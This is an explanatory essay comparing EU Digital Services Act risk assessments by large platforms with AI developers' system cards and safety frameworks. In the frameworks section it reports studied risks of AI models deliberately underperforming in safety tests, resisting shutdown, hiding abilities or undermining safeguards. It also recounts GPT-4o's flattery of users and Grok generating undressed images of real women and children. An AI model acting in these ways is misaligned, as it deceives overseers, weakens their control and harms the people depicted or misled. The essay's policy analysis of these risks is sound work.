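# What large platforms' risk assessments under EU law teach about AI developers' safety documents

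## The documents and the laws that require them

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law, sets rules for online services, from small forums to global social networks. Its strictest rules apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. Their operators must study each year how the service could harm society, act against the harms they find, pay an outside firm to audit them and publish the results. Companies that build advanced AI models publish model cards, system cards and safety frameworks for a similar purpose. These documents describe what a model can do, which dangers the company tested for and what protections it added. Companies first published them voluntarily, but laws in the EU, California and New York now require part of this practice.

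Large platforms and AI developers each know the most about their own products, and they also write the documents that describe the risks. Platforms have published their assessments under a legal duty since late 2024, so auditors, researchers and regulators have had time to compare what the companies wrote with what they did. The laws on AI documents are newer, and nobody has a record of the same depth for them.

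### The yearly cycle under the DSA

The cycle begins when a service enters the strict tier. This happens once it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates it as a "very large online platform" or "very large online search engine" (a designated platform, for short). The threshold equals a tenth of the EU's population, and Article 33, in the text on file with the Council of the European Union, lets the Commission adjust it when the population grows or shrinks by 5%. The user numbers come mostly from the companies, which must publish them, but the Commission can also use other evidence, so a company can't avoid designation by withholding its numbers. A service leaves the tier after a full year below the threshold. Some companies have challenged their designation in court. According to the running list of these cases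 in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both lost at the EU's General Court and have appealed.

The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the company must finish its first risk assessment by then. Article 34 tells it to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of the service or from the way people use it. A systemic risk, for this purpose, is a risk to society in one of four areas:

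- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, among them privacy, free expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 34 also requires the company to consider whether such risks come from its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees), its content moderation, its terms of use and how it enforces them, its advertising systems or its handling of data. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, for instance by networks of fake accounts, and differences between countries and languages. The company therefore has to assess its own product, and can't properly meet the duty by only listing bad things that users post.

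The law requires the assessment to consider severity and probability but sets no method for measuring either, so the results varied. *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's review of the first published reports, attributes the variation to the lack of formal guidance from the Commission.

The law requires an extra assessment before any launch that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks, because a yearly assessment would miss a risky feature launched a week after it was finished. Albert (2024) reports in *DSA risk assessment reports* that the Commission opened formal proceedings when it thought TikTok had skipped this step for its Lite Rewards programme, and that TikTok then withdrew the programme from the EU.

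Article 35 requires the company to adopt safeguards, which the law calls mitigation measures. They must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and fit the particular risks the company found. The article lists many options, including redesigning an interface, testing an algorithm, checking users' ages and labelling deepfakes, but leaves the choice to the company. It also requires the company to consider the safeguards' effects on fundamental rights. For example, a filter that removed every post about suicide might reduce one risk while silencing people looking for help.

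Article 37 requires a designated platform to pay for an audit at least once a year. The audit covers the risk assessment and the platform's other duties under the same chapter of the law. To protect the auditor's independence, the firm can't have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous twelve months or sell them in the following twelve, it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years running, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it could not reach a conclusion (a "disclaimer of opinion"), it must explain why. Anything short of "positive" comes with recommendations and a suggested deadline. The platform then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do or why it won't follow the advice.

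Article 42 requires the company to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, together with the risk assessment report, the list of safeguards, the audit implementation report and information about any consultations with outsiders. The company may cut passages that would reveal confidential information, weaken the security of the service, undermine public security or harm users, but it must send regulators the full text with its reasons for each cut. In its questions and answers on the subject, the European Commission says that cuts should be exceptional and visible, with text blacked out rather than silently deleted, and warns that it may treat an unjustified cut as a breach of the law.

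The Commission enforces the law. It can request information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and finally decide that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can separately fine a company up to 1% of turnover for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. A company can settle by offering binding commitments. The Commission's heaviest fines so far have been against large marketplaces and social networks.

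### Three public rounds, and the age of what they contain

In the first public round, by Albert's count, 19 of the 25 services then on the list published risk assessment reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024. The second round came in late November 2025, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The third is still under way. On 1 December 2026, Scott and Jahangir noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that some companies had yet to publish.

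Companies have written one more risk assessment than the public rounds suggest, because the first, from 2023, predates the duty to publish. That duty begins with the first audit, a year after the other duties, and the European Commission has only encouraged companies to release earlier assessments. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to Meta's first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram, including the one from 2023.

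In the first round of risk assessments, LinkedIn's was under 40 pages and Snapchat's was more than 200. Google covered YouTube in one large report with its search engine, app store, maps and shopping service. Almost all the assessments were PDFs, and only Wikipedia published its assessment on an ordinary web page.

They also describe the past, mostly because of the timetable. According to the DSA Observatory's *Counting the days*, a newly designated service has four months to complete its first assessment, another year until its first audit and up to three months more before it must publish, for a total of up to 19 months. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, the duties applied from August 2023, the audit reports fell due around the end of August 2024 and publication followed three months later.

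The audit adds its own delay because an auditor needs a closed period to examine. Under the Commission's detailed audit rules (available on EUR-Lex), each period starts where the last one ended and closes early enough for the auditor to finish within the year. The audit report released by X (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. When the second round appeared in late November 2025, the oldest events in that period were fifteen months old and the newest were almost five. The third round has the same lag. TikTok's new report gives a figure of 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated, but Scott and Jahangir note that the figure covers April 2025 to March 2026, so it leaves out the eight months before publication.

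Most of the first reports, which came out in late 2024, covered September 2022 to August 2023, because many companies thought the law required them to publish the assessment that the auditor had examined, not their latest one. Meta, AliExpress and Wikipedia published only their newer assessments, and Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest published both. The Commission has since clarified that companies must publish the latest assessment, even if no auditor has examined it yet. This gives readers more recent information, but a risk assessment report and the audit report published with it may cover different periods. Anyone who wants to know what the auditor thought of a particular assessment may have to wait for the next round.

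Companies must send each document to the Commission without undue delay once it is complete, including the extra assessments they make before risky launches. The public waits longer, and a feature launched in the summer may not appear in any published report until the end of the following year.

### What AI developers publish

The model card is the oldest and shortest of the AI documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed a page or two to go with each machine-learning model. The card would state who built the model, which uses they intended and which they ruled out, what data they used, and how well the model worked for different groups of people, for example by age or skin type. The natural reader was another developer deciding whether to use the model.

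Leading developers now use a longer form, the system card. OpenAI published one with its model GPT-4 in March 2023. The "system" is the model together with surrounding measures such as filters, usage rules and monitoring. A recent system card typically reports tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also describes hired experts' attempts to break the safeguards and any deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour that testers saw, and it gives the developer's reasons for releasing the model. Many system cards are over a hundred pages long. Safety researchers, journalists, business customers and, increasingly, officials read them. Because a system card comes out with a new model, its information is much more recent at publication than that in a platform's report. But it describes the model as testers found it shortly before release, and it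 usually contains little about how millions of people later used it.

A safety framework is a policy that a developer writes in advance, and it contains no test results. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. The framework also specifies which tests the company will run and who inside the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Outsiders mostly learn whether a developer followed its framework from system cards, which the developer also writes.

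The newest type is the periodic risk report. It covers a developer's models together, sometimes including models that only its own staff use, and makes a case for how much risk remains with safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months. Of all the AI documents, this is the most similar to the platforms' risk assessment report because it is published on a schedule rather than at a product launch.

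AI developers began publishing safety documents voluntarily. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Nobody could fine them for breaking these promises, and developers decided for themselves which documents a release required. In the spring of 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available some weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

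### What the law now requires of AI developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of models "with systemic risk". Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, specifies what documents they should write, which the article does not. The Code's safety and security chapter, one of three, is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but only harmonised technical standards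 provide a formal presumption of conformity.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework and, before it puts a model on the EU market, a Safety and Security Model Report. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It publishes only summaries, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The DSA, by contrast, makes publication the default and requires a company to justify each omission.

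California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and puts much more weight on publication. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and states how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information. These developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,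 or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

SB 53 largely lets a company decide what to put in its framework, but makes it a violation for the company not to follow that framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives careful lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to follow the California law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

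| Law | Who must comply | What they must write | What the public sees | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Designated platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Yearly risk assessment report; audit implementation report | Both, along with the audit report, within three months of the audit | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Framework; a report on each model | Summaries, where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
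| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Framework; transparency report for each new model; summaries of risk from internal use | Framework and transparency reports | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | Framework; transparency reports; incident reports | Framework and transparency reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

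The maximum fines differ by more than is obvious from the table. Under the DSA, the maximum would be $30 million for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it runs into the billions for the largest technology companies. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whatever the company's size.

### Two legal meanings of systemic risk

"Systemic risk" means different things in the DSA and the AI Act. The DSA has no general definition, but Article 34 lists four areas, and any risk in those areas that stems from a large service or its use can count. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products that other companies build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed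 the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

Which risks the definition covers depends largely on the word "specific". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three readings. If a whole category of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If advanced models only had to have the relevant ability, even one they share with ordinary models, then invented facts and large-scale discrimination would also count. They conclude, with some regret, that the law supports a reading between these two, in which a risk counts when advanced models make it markedly greater. That reading excludes any danger that is just as high with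 an older model, however high it is.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk may well not cover sexualised deepfakes, because image generators far from the frontier can produce them. Under the DSA, any large platform on which they spread clearly has to assess them as illegal content, as an attack on dignity and privacy, and as gender-based violence. Help with making a pathogen, by contrast, is covered more directly by the AI Act's Code of Practice. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The DSA does not list help with making a pathogen, though a platform might treat it under public security or illegal content. Of the Code's four risks, only harmful manipulation overlaps much with the DSA's list. Fundamental rights are not among the four. A signatory must consider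 them when it looks for further risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will have much effect in practice.

The two laws also describe the spread of harm differently. In the DSA, harm spreads from one user to another, while in the AI Act it spreads from a model to the services built on it.

Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They have a good case where the harm is widespread and the technology ordinary. They also find it odd that, under the AI Act's wording, a model can stop meeting the definition of systemic risk when rivals overtake it, even though its users and its dangers stay the same. Their argument is weaker as a criticism of who has to write the documents. A legislature may sensibly put the heaviest duties on a handful of developers. Hacker and colleagues accept this, but they want the law to state that choice openly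 and separately from its definition of risk.

### ChatGPT becomes a designated platform

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which put an AI developer under the same duty as large platforms. It also designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier, which has 28 services.

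Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain the legal basis for treating ChatGPT as a search engine, which is not an obvious category for a chatbot. They had recommended this approach three years earlier. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT has offered this since it gained access to the web. OpenAI had already been treating ChatGPT as a search engine in its DSA transparency reports. The company put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold.

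The designation is based on search, but people also use ChatGPT to write, program and talk through their troubles. It is not yet clear how much of this other use OpenAI's risk assessment has to cover, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds. How the DSA's duties relate to those of the AI Act is also unsettled. Under Recital 118, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, work done under the DSA counts as fulfilling the AI Act's risk duties for models inside designated platforms, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Help with biological weapons could be such a risk, because the two laws list very different risks, and OpenAI would then have to give the Commission two separate accounts of the same product. The company has until January 2027 to comply with the DSA's additional duties, and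 its first public report isn't due before 2028.

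## Naming the risks: outside misuse or the product's own design

A risk assessment starts with a list of risks, and its author has to decide what causes each one. Suppose a 14-year-old sees hundreds of videos about extreme dieting. The platform can write that users posted harmful videos, or that its recommender system kept showing her more of them because she kept watching. Both may be true, but the first explanation calls for moderators and filters, while the second requires the company to change the part of the product that keeps people watching.

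Article 34 of the DSA covers risks from both outside misuse and the product's own design. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points to Recital 84 in the law's preamble, which tells companies to focus on all relevant algorithmic systems, "in particular their recommender systems and advertising systems". The European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators meet, takes the same view. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the Board's first annual report describes systemic risks as a matter of design, functioning and large-scale effects, as opposed to individual pieces of content. Most platforms have nevertheless written mainly about the harm that outsiders cause.

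### How the platforms describe the cause

X says in its *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2024) that it operates in a "multi-platform risk environment", where bad actors can misuse X as they misuse other social networks. It adds that many harms on X are extensions of harms that already exist offline. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) treats this passage as X's definition of systemic risk and argues that it shifts responsibility from the company to the bad actors.

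That reading is a little too strong. The passage appears under a heading about misuse, and two pages later X concedes that its recommendations "may amplify content" and that a harmful post stays eligible for recommendation until X's systems flag it. But X gives the product much less attention than misuse. Its subsection on design and functionality mostly lists features, such as posts and live video, and refers readers to the previous year's report for the safety tools. The subsection names one harm that a feature may have caused, that public "likes" may have led people to censor themselves. X mentions this while explaining that it has made likes private. A year later, X (2025) reused the "multi-platform" paragraph word for word.

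Any large social network could publish that paragraph, so readers learn nothing specific to X from it. The Commission similarly criticised the online marketplace Temu for relying on general information about the industry in its risk assessment.

Meta's assessments are far more detailed. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, counts 122 risks in the Facebook report, grouped into 19 "problem areas". Most of these correspond to Meta's own Community Standards, the rules on what users may post. Meta also added a category that the law does not list, "Deceptive and Misleading", for behaviour and content "designed to deceive, mislead, or defraud users usually for personal gain". Other platforms only subdivided the law's four areas, and Watolla suggests that the addition may show how large the problem is on Meta's services. Meta deserves some credit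 for going beyond the legal list, but the new category still describes what scammers do. An advertising system that picked out the users most likely to fall for a scam would not fit the definition, because nobody designed it to defraud anyone.

Meta started from its own rules and so left out harms that break none of them. Bernard found little or nothing about excessive use, lost sleep, beauty filters, users comparing themselves with others, or the amplification of posts that provoke outrage. He also noted that the method favours Meta, which already has staff and tools for enforcing its rules and can therefore report that it is managing the risks. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations, make the same criticism and add that the Facebook and Instagram reports are nearly identical, although the two services have different users and content. That is to be expected if Meta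 drew up the list of risks from a rulebook that both services share.

TikTok presented its recommender system mainly as a protection. According to Bernard's summary of its first report, the company said that its For You feed excludes some risky videos, that staff review a video once it reaches a certain number of views, and that extreme material rarely has the broad appeal it needs to spread. These may be good safeguards, but TikTok wrote almost nothing about harm the feed might do when it works as intended.

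Google's report shows that a company can identify risks in its own design. Google named 40 risks across its services, and almost half concerned how the services work. These included AI systems that behave unexpectedly, policies that reproduce bias, and harms resembling addiction.

### What reviewers found in the first round

The Knight-Georgetown Institute called the first round an important step, because major platforms had never before reported on how their services might contribute to such risks in the EU. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) also praises specific parts of the reports. Google wrote that YouTube's features might stimulate behavioural addiction in children, and listed break reminders and disabling autoplay on supervised accounts as safeguards. Microsoft acknowledged that Bing's ranking could contribute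 to several risks at once. Meta recognised that giving less weight to shares and comments could limit the spread of problematic posts on sensitive topics. The group also credited X, whose report it otherwise found "strikingly limited", with citing research for some of its decisions.

The main weakness both reviews found was that the companies wrote mostly about what users post and much less about how the product might cause or worsen harm. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that Snap's seven pages on physical and mental well-being dealt largely with content. Snap failed to consider whether disappearing messages, a map of friends' locations, or a feature that recommended adults to minors as contacts might expose young people to unwanted contact or encourage compulsive use. According to the coordination group, the term "problematic use" appears only once in Facebook's 95 pages, as background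 to a safeguard.

Sometimes a company named a design risk and then addressed a different one. X wrote in its first report that heavy use of social media may raise the risk of depression, anxiety and self-harm, but the safeguard it cited was a rule against posts that encourage suicide or self-harm. As the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group pointed out, this does little about heavy use. Moderation also can't deal with posts that are harmful only in quantity, since no single post breaks a rule. The group cited a test on YouTube that simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders for the first time. Of the videos YouTube then suggested, one in three contained harmful material on eating disorders, and nearly three in four were about eating disorders or weight loss. Google had named addiction as a design risk, but the group treated these recommendations as a gap in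 Google's assessment.

The coordination group's members campaign for stricter platform rules, and the group chose to focus on Google, Meta, TikTok and X. But its finding doesn't depend on its politics. Bernard, who used to run a content moderation team, had noticed the same gap in the same companies' reports some months earlier. Liberties and EPD have since made the treatment of design one of four benchmarks in *From First to Second Iteration*, their comparison of the first two rounds.

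### Grok, a source of harm inside the platform

In late 2025 and early 2026, some people on X used Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot, to alter photos of real women and children so that they appeared undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. These images resulted both from users' requests and from Grok's ability to fulfil them.

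Data from the non-profit AI Forensics help to separate outside misuse from the effects of the product's own design. Its report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* covers a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. About half showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. By 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%, which AI Forensics took as a sign that X had added safeguards. Publicity may also have discouraged some users, but such a large drop within two weeks suggests that the number of these images depended heavily on settings the company controlled.

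According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. The first predates Grok's launch in November 2023, so her criticism applies to the reports of 2024 and 2025. The 2024 report has a passage devoted to AI-generated deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, in the chapter that covers gender-based violence. X had therefore recognised such images as a risk, but it did not treat its own chatbot as a possible source of them.

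The DSA requires a platform to assess its "related systems" but does not define the term, so X might argue that Grok is a separate product. CREATe thinks the law applies broadly and that generative AI bots are obviously algorithmic systems. Vergnolle, who examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way. She asks the Commission to stop platforms from leaving integrated services out of their assessments at will. The boundary matters in practice because Grok also has its own website and apps, where AI Forensics researchers could produce far more explicit images than on X. AI Forensics wrote in January 2026 that the DSA did not cover the website and apps.

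The Commission opened an investigation that month. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, it said it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and had sent it the extra assessment the law requires before a risky launch. Scott and Jahangir found that in its next annual report, published while the investigation was open, X now acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but discusses the risk mostly as one of images made elsewhere. In the same round, Google added risks that involve no bad actor, such as people turning to AI when they think about suicide or forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

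### The companies' side

Misuse by outsiders is a large problem. In each quarter from mid-2022 to early 2023, YouTube closed more than five million channels for spam. Meta reported that attackers had shared known child abuse images to get other people's accounts disabled. An assessment that ignored such people would be poor. Abuse also moves between services, as X wrote. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) quotes Meta's observation that several influence operations had shifted much of their activity "to platforms with fewer safeguards". This supports X's picture of a shared environment but also shows that it is incomplete. If abusers choose services by their safeguards, each company's decisions help determine how much abuse it attracts.

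Causation is also hard to isolate. In its first report, X discussed research that found its recommender systems could amplify accounts of some political leanings more than others. The researchers found no single factor behind the effect, and the same algorithm had different effects in different circumstances. Depression and political polarisation are even harder to attribute to a platform, since they develop over years and have many other causes.

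However, companies can isolate causes by running experiments. X cited one in 2024 to show the value of Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to misleading posts. In an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions of a product, X found that a note caused a large drop in reposts. The company could use the same method to measure how a change in ranking affects the number of harmful posts people see. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has recommended that risk assessments draw on the combined results of such product experiments. These results would show what content a feed gives people, though they would not settle whether the feed causes depression.

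The companies' fear of legal consequences probably explains more of the silence. Bernard notes that a company that volunteers details about its risks may invite regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity, and he doubts that companies will provide them without very specific guidance from the Commission. The fear has some basis, since the Commission cited TikTok's 2023 and 2024 risk assessments when it opened its investigation into the company's handling of the Romanian presidential election. If a company describes its feed as harmful, its opponents can quote the description, which is easier than proving that leaving the subject out was a failure. Google still named behavioural addiction despite facing the same risk, so the other companies' silence was not unavoidable.

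### Which risks AI safety frameworks cover

AI developers also have to choose which risks and causes to name in their safety frameworks. The table sorts the main risk areas in three frameworks by cause. It uses OpenAI's April 2025 version, which in May 2026 the company still called the foundation of its approach, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version.

| Developer | Harm through malicious users | Harm from the model's own behaviour or the developer's own use of it |
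|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage by a model with wide access; automated AI research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; nuclear and radiological weapons (under study) | AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy, hiding abilities, self-replication and undermining safeguards (all under study) |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Automated AI research; models that deceive or resist their overseers |

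All three developers name their own product as a possible cause of disaster, which most platforms avoided doing. They worry about misalignment, meaning that training may produce a model with aims its developer did not intend. Such a model might deliberately perform badly in a safety test or try to prevent its own shutdown, even without a malicious user. Automated AI research is a different kind of danger, which comes from the developer's decision to let models speed up the building of their successors.

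OpenAI attaches fewer obligations to these risks than to misuse. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The items marked "under study" in the table are "Research Categories", which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. A commentary on the new version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI therefore recognises that a model might undermine its safeguards, but no level of that ability by itself requires the company to act.

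The criteria also explain much of what OpenAI's framework omits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops slowly, so it would probably fail the last test. Discrimination is not new, so it fails too. A risk that nobody can yet measure is excluded, however severe. Anthropic was also selective in its first risk report under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), writing that it would focus on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

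Developers have a good reason to keep these lists short. A capability threshold can require expensive safeguards or delay a release, and a company is unlikely to accept this for dozens of risks. Some of the missing subjects do appear in system cards, which may report tests for bias, flattery or emotional reliance. Unlike a threshold, however, these test results don't commit the developer to anything.

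The omitted risks include harms that come directly from ordinary training and release decisions. In late April 2025, two weeks after it published the framework, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company traced the fault partly to its new use of people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a training signal. No malicious user was involved, and the problem fitted none of the framework's categories. Harmful social media feeds have a similar cause, since in both cases a company tunes a system to users' immediate reactions and gets more of whatever pleases them or holds their attention.

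OpenAI has also moved persuasion out of the framework. It now handles it through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Only the Model Spec addresses how the model itself might influence the people who talk to it, while the limits and investigations cover people who use the model to persuade others. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, still requires it to assess harmful manipulation.

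The risks a company lists depend a good deal on who asks for the list. Google included unhealthy relationships with chatbots in its 2026 report under the DSA, but Google DeepMind's framework has no such risk area. OpenAI will soon have to write both kinds of document. Under the DSA, it must assess risks to users' mental well-being. If some users come to depend on its chatbot, OpenAI will have to decide how much of that dependence is due to their own vulnerability and how much to the way it trained the model to respond.

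## Rating the risks: severity scales and capability thresholds

After listing its risks, a company has to decide which are serious. The DSA requires platforms to consider severity and probability, and most do so in four steps. They first score how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. They then combine the two scores into an inherent risk, the risk without any safeguards. Next, they judge how strong their safeguards are. Finally, they state a residual risk, their own estimate of the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

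AI developers mostly do not use severity scales in their safety frameworks. They set a capability threshold in advance and decide whether each new model has reached it.

### The platforms' scales

Watolla compared the severity and probability scales in the social media companies' 2024 reports. Google published neither. Snapchat had three levels for both, and Pinterest had four for both. LinkedIn, TikTok and X had five levels for severity and four for probability. Meta also had five levels for severity.

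The companies also define severity differently. X considers how grave the harm is, how many people in the EU it reaches and whether it can be undone. Google leaves out the number of people. Meta and TikTok consider who is affected, but not whether the harm can be undone. TikTok uses "scope" for the number of people affected, which X calls "scale". LinkedIn borrowed a model from environmental impact assessment, according to Lawfare, and looks at which systems a risk affects, including political, security and societal ones. A grave, irreversible harm to a few people could therefore rank high on one platform and in the middle on another, and a "medium" from TikTok is hard to compare with a "medium" from Pinterest.

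The law lets platforms measure risk in different ways, and a video app and a professional network may have good reasons to do so. Readers therefore need to understand each company's own scale, and often they can't. TikTok's first report gave only residual ratings. Bernard found that it described the severity of several risks as "material", a word that isn't on TikTok's own scale. Google clearly rated its risks internally, because its first report mentions "one of the higher" ratings, but it published no table of them. Its auditor, EY, recommended that Google document its scoring well enough for someone else to repeat it.

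### How X got from high to low

X's 2024 report is the easiest to follow because it explains the steps in words for each of 13 risk areas. Its treatment of child sexual abuse material is a good example.

X estimated probability from the accounts it had suspended and the posts it had removed, and concluded that it ranged from "likely" to "almost certain". For severity, it rated the gravity of the harm as very high and the damage as irreversible, but the reach as only moderate, because such material made up a small share of user reports. It therefore rated both severity and inherent risk as "high". X then graded its safeguards as "managed", which brought the residual risk down to "low".

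The other areas went through the same steps. The table gives six of the 13.

| Risk on X, 2024 | Inherent risk | Grade of the safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Critical | Defined | High |
| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium |
| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low |
| Gender-based violence | High | Defined | Medium |
| Public health and well-being | Medium | Defined | Low |
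| Intellectual property | Low | Defined | Low |

In these six areas, "defined" safeguards lower a risk by one level and "managed" safeguards lower it by two, except in intellectual property, where the risk starts at low and stays there. The grade of the safeguards therefore determines whether a high inherent risk ends up as medium or low, so a reader would want to know how the two grades differ.

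X's descriptions of its safeguard grades overlap a great deal. It says its "managed" safeguards against child abuse material have an established process for using feedback to correct deficiencies, and it uses almost the same sentence for its "defined" safeguards for public health. Sometimes it gives a clearer reason for a grade. For example, it graded its safeguards against gender-based violence as only "defined" because it did not proactively look for nude images posted without consent. Mostly, though, the grades describe how well X has organised the work, such as whether procedures are documented and repeatable, and a well-organised team can still miss most of what it is looking for. X lists effectiveness among its grading criteria, but the public text on child abuse material includes no estimate of how much gets past the safeguards.

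The inputs have problems too. X concedes that users may not report every kind of violation at the same rate. Reports probably undercount child abuse material, because people who exchange it in private messages have no reason to report it. Enforcement counts are also a strange basis for rating inherent risk, which is supposed to leave safeguards out. A platform that dismissed half its moderators would remove fewer posts and could conclude that the risk had become less likely. According to Bernard, Google called the rating of inherent risk "necessarily theoretical, imprecise, and abstract", because its services had long had safeguards and nobody could observe how the services would work without them.

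As a last step, X sorts its risks into three tiers by residual risk and uses the tiers to decide what to work on first. Tier 1 is the most urgent, and X put child abuse material in Tier 3, together with copyright infringement. X promised to keep improving its work on both. The low residual risk may be correct, but the public can't check it because X redacted nearly all the enforcement figures behind the ratings. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), a civil society review of five platforms, also objects that X discloses no thresholds or criteria for each tier. X prints its scoring matrices in an annex, so readers can follow the labels from step to step, but it doesn't give the evidence that it chose the right label at each step.

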